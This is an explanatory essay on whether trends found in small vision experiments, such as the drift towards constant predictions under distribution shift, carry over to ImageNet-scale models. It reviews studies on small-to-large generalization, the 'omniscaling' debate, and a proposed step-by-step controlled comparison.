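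Several attempts to preserve pretrained networks' robustness during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 failed. One experiment tested whether networks lost robustness because they forgot their pretraining. A ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional robustness. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised peak robustness, but the network ended up less accurate than one trained on 5,000 random images.

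Skipping fine-tuning did preserve robustness. Andreassen and colleagues took a JFT-trained classifier and matched its original classes to ImageNet's. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was as high as zero-shot CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower and it had never learned from captions. A version of CLIP with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness. The same pretrained model can therefore appear robust when tested zero-shot but not after training on ImageNet.

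## Reasons to expect, or doubt, that a small-scale trend will scale

A researcher with only small-scale results can still give reasons to expect a trend to hold on ImageNet. The argument has three premises:

1. The trend comes from a mechanism inside the network and is not a quirk of one dataset.
2. The mechanism depends only on features that all such networks share, such as gradient training, ReLU layers and the cross-entropy loss.
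3. Larger networks trained on larger datasets keep those features.

If all three premises are true, the trend should at least go in the same direction at both scales. The drift towards a constant prediction is a useful test case because Kang and colleagues gathered some evidence on each premise.

To show that a mechanism causes a trend, an experimenter needs cases with and without the mechanism. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a weakening signal from the image, and their two exceptions support this explanation because the signal grew in both. A stronger test would restore the signal from unfamiliar images to its normal strength and check whether the drift disappears.

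To show that the mechanism needs only shared features, an experimenter has to change the other features and see whether the trend survives. The drift survived changes to the normalisation layers and appeared with three loss functions, so it does not require cross-entropy. But the supporting theorem covers only ReLU networks, while most vision transformers use GELU, a smoother function. The small networks also all had only ten classes, and the number of classes had the largest influence on the tunnel effect in the experiments by Harun and colleagues.

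Confirming that a ResNet-50 has ReLU layers is not enough to establish the last premise, because the same ingredients may have a weaker effect in a larger network, or something new may outweigh them. The best evidence is a measurement of the mechanism in the large network, such as Kang and colleagues' ImageNet check, and a researcher who has that measurement is no longer relying on small experiments alone.

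König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make a similar point about all research that uses small models as stand-ins for large ones. They define the effect of a change *a* to a training recipe ψ as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where *y* is the outcome of interest and ∅ means no change. A small experiment measures this effect for a smaller recipe, ψ′. Whether the effect is the same for ψ is a question of external validity, and König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models cannot settle it. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, so smaller models cannot reveal them at all.

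One argument for small models is that they can use the same treatment and outcome as the large model. Research on distribution shift often loses this advantage because it tests small models on rotated digits and large models on paintings. The small experiment may then measure the wrong thing, in addition to being at the wrong scale.

### How well small models predict large ones

Small models can predict how large models will behave when the data stay the same. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The choice of training data generally had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted the large models' losses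 poorly on two question-answering tests and well on the other four tests. On some tests, small models predicted the large models' losses well even though their own answers were no better than guesses.

Khaddaj and colleagues also studied ResNets of different widths on ImageNet. They used each network to estimate how much individual training images helped or hurt its predictions, then tested whether these estimates predicted the largest network's losses after training on random subsets of those images. The average rank correlation was 0.21 with estimates from the largest network and 0.19 with estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' estimates were nearly as good as the large network's, although both were weak predictors. This comparison varied network size on a single dataset, whereas moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes both.

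Changing the dataset seems to hurt numerical predictions more than rankings. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements from early in training to predict a network's final performance. A predictor fitted to ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format, compared with 3.8 for a predictor fitted on Fashion-MNIST itself. But across six such changes of dataset, the predicted and actual rankings still correlated at 0.52 to 0.89. This is a reason to expect the direction of a trend to carry over more often than its size.

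Poor tuning can also hide a trend in small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates. In the smallest models, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance (1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴) of finding at least one good setting for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the 134-million-parameter model.

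Lourie and colleagues could not see the usual relation between model size and loss when they tried four settings per size, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. They trust small experiments more for qualitative conclusions than for exact extrapolation, because small errors grow when researchers extend a curve to larger models. Their advice is about changing a model while keeping the training data fixed, so it may not apply fully to a move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

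*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) identifies a related weakness in work that uses small models to choose training data: researchers often train every model with identical settings. It also notes that relatively few studies have systematically tested when conclusions from small models hold for large ones.

### The "omniscaling" debate

The forum post *Omniscaling to MNIST* proposes a rule of thumb for choosing AI safety projects. The rule assumes that good ideas "omniscale", meaning that they work for every size of model and every kind of data. On that assumption, any idea that fails on MNIST is bad, and those that succeed might be good and deserve a more realistic test.

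Finding a trend on MNIST is never enough to infer that it will appear on ImageNet-R. Even if it is true that a truly general trend should also appear on MNIST, it does not follow that a trend on MNIST is general.

One argument for the rule is that MNIST experiments are fast. The post's code trains 256 small networks for ten passes through MNIST in 15 seconds on one GPU. The post also lists successful ideas that were tested early on MNIST, including dropout and the Adam optimiser. But a list of successes cannot show how reliable MNIST is as a test, because it leaves out ideas that worked on MNIST and failed later, as well as good ideas that researchers dropped after a poor MNIST result.

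The author also grants that the assumption is not true in general. Good learning methods often exploit the structure of a particular kind of data, and natural language has structure that MNIST lacks. Some important properties also appear only in large models. The author still recommends making the assumption as a habit, because it speeds up research and guards against ideas that depend on incidental features of current models.

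A commenter agreed with starting small but thought MNIST was a bad choice because even logistic regression can nearly solve it. The commenter argued that researchers who use MNIST will discard good ideas that only help on harder problems, and keep ideas that only work on very easy datasets. The commenter also considered CIFAR very easy.

In an invented example, 10 out of 100 ideas would work on ImageNet. Six of those 10 also work on MNIST, as do 18 of the other 90. A researcher who keeps only the ideas that work on MNIST discards four that would work on ImageNet, and only six of the 24 kept would work there.

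*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) gives figures that support the complaint about MNIST and introduces MNIST-1D, which replaces each digit image with a sequence of 40 numbers.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% |

MNIST barely separates the two kinds of network, while MNIST-1D separates them by 26 points with much smaller inputs, so a small dataset can still be hard. But results on a harder dataset may not transfer to other datasets. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function that clearly beat ReLU and other standard choices there. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its final test loss was only average.

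Suggested alternatives to MNIST include Fashion-MNIST, Tiny ImageNet and full ImageNet, which modern hardware has made more practical to use. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST but has the same image size and number of classes, so most of the differences from ImageNet would remain. Tiny ImageNet would remove more of these differences.

### Six changes at once

Experiments on rotated digits and on ImageNet-R differ in at least six ways. The table shows the differences in Kang and colleagues' experiments, with typical values for image size and training time.

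| | Rotated MNIST digits | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 28 × 28, grey | about 224 × 224, colour |
| Classes | 10 | 200 |
| Architecture | 4 layers | ResNet-50 |
| Training | often under a minute, no augmentation | hours or days, with random crops and flips |
| Type of shift | synthetic (rotation) | natural (style and material) |
| Strength of shift | adjustable | fixed, with no natural scale |

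If a trend appears in both the small-scale and ImageNet tests, it does not require small images, ten classes, a shallow network, short training or rotation, so one agreement can rule out many possible limits. Agreement is weaker evidence when the prediction is vague. Two tests can easily agree by chance on whether a trend goes up, goes down or stays flat, but they are much less likely to agree by chance on a specific prediction, such as outputs that approach the class frequencies. The tests can also agree because one difference between them strengthens the trend and another weakens it.

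If the trend fails on ImageNet-R, any of the six changes could be responsible, alone or in combination, which leaves 63 possibilities (2⁶ − 1). Measuring each change separately and adding the effects may not explain the failure, because changes can interact. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* reports that one predictor moved from CIFAR-10 to Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.922 with the same network and 0.938 when the network changed too.

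Recent studies that cover both scales still have this problem. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a modified AlexNet for CIFAR-10 and larger networks for ImageNet. Its shifted test images for CIFAR-10 include house numbers, which are not among CIFAR-10's classes, while those for ImageNet are the renditions in ImageNet-R.

### A controlled comparison

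A better experiment would change one factor at a time. The following sequence would test whether predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) as noise increases. It starts with a ResNet-18 and uses the same five noise levels until the last step.

| Step | Data and network | Factor isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10: 50,000 images, 32 × 32, ResNet-18 | starting point |
| 2 | 50,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 | source of the photographs |
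| 3 | 50,000 photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, 32 × 32 | number and fineness of classes |
| 4 | the same photographs at 224 × 224 | resolution |
| 5 | all ImageNet training photographs of those 200 classes | amount of data |
| 6 | all 1,000 classes | full ImageNet (more classes and more data) |
| 7 | the same data with a ResNet-50 | size of the network |
| 8 | the same networks, tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | type of shift |

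Independent noise of the same strength per pixel obscures large shapes much less in a 224 × 224 image than in a 32 × 32 one. The larger image has 7 × 7 = 49 pixels for each pixel of the smaller one, and averaging over 49 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of seven. An experimenter could avoid this difference by creating the noise at 32 × 32 and enlarging it. The network's design may also affect the comparison, because ResNets designed for large images usually shrink them in the first layers. Running both the large-image and small-image versions of the network on small images would show whether this matters.

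Step 3 changes the objects in the photographs as well as the number of classes. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) describes a way to keep the images fixed while changing the number of classes. The paper compares ordinary training with a method that trains each layer separately. On artificial data, the layer-by-layer method's advantage grew with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it did worse than ordinary training, and the gap was larger with 100 classes than with 10.

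CIFAR-100 has two sets of labels for the same pictures, one with 100 narrow classes and one with 20 broad ones, so the study used it to test the effect of the number of classes separately from the choice of images. The method trailed by 11.4 points with the narrow labels and 8.0 with the broad ones, which suggests that the number of classes matters. But the networks had not finished training, and longer training changed the gap for the narrow labels by 5.4 points, more than the 3.4-point difference between the two sets of labels. Each step of the sequence therefore needs networks trained until the result is stable, with learning rates and other settings tuned separately.

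*An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) offers a simple precedent for varying the amount of data. It shuffles the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images once and takes the first *N*, so each larger training set contains all the smaller ones. Testing several network sizes would be better than testing two. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares two families of models by fitting curves across many amounts of compute, which shows whether the difference between them grows or shrinks with scale.

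The last step would be more informative if the researcher also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on shrunken drawings of their own classes. The next table gives invented results for how much the average distance from the OCS falls under each shift.

| Network | Strong noise | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 35% | 10% |

The effect falls from 40% for noise on CIFAR-10 to 10% for drawings on ImageNet. The full table shows that the type of shift accounts for 25 points of that drop and scale for 5. A researcher who compared only those two results might attribute the drop to scale.

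Zhang and colleagues compared detectors of unfamiliar objects on a sequence of this kind. They trained ResNet-18s with nearly the same recipe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with three runs each, and tested a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results on the same four datasets and adds two transformers for full ImageNet. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' AUROC for two detectors on the easier unfamiliar images. One detector uses the probability of the top class, and the other, ASH, removes most of the activations in a late layer before scoring the image.

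| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 90.7% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| ASH | 78.5% | 80.6% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

ASH goes from 12 points behind on CIFAR-10 to 3 points ahead on CIFAR-100. The two tests share the same network design, image size, number of training images and unfamiliar test images, so low resolution cannot explain why ASH does badly on CIFAR-10. The reason is probably the number of classes or their difficulty, since ordinary accuracy fell from 95% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-100.

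On the harder unfamiliar images, ASH was still 1 point behind on ImageNet-200 but 2 points ahead on full ImageNet. The cause of that reversal is unclear because the network, its training and the number of classes all changed together.

These experiments concern new objects rather than renditions. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* shows that a reduced ImageNet can give usable scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Three conventionally trained ImageNet-100 models correctly classified 50% to 61% of the renditions and 46% to 58% of the sketches, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

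Each step also needs several random seeds, because results vary more between runs on sketches than on ordinary photographs. Running five seeds would show whether a change exceeds that variation, but not whether the result holds for other small datasets, since all five networks would learn from the same images.

The researcher should decide before the experiment which results would count against transfer. If the drift reverses at some step in nearly every run, by more than the variation between seeds, its direction has not carried over. If the drift follows the same curve but is weaker, only its size has not carried over. An average effect near zero with a wide margin of error would be inconclusive.

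The drift could also appear on ImageNet even if the signal from the image does not weaken. The trend would then hold on ImageNet but its explanation would not, so a shared mechanism would not be a reason to expect the same trend in the next network.
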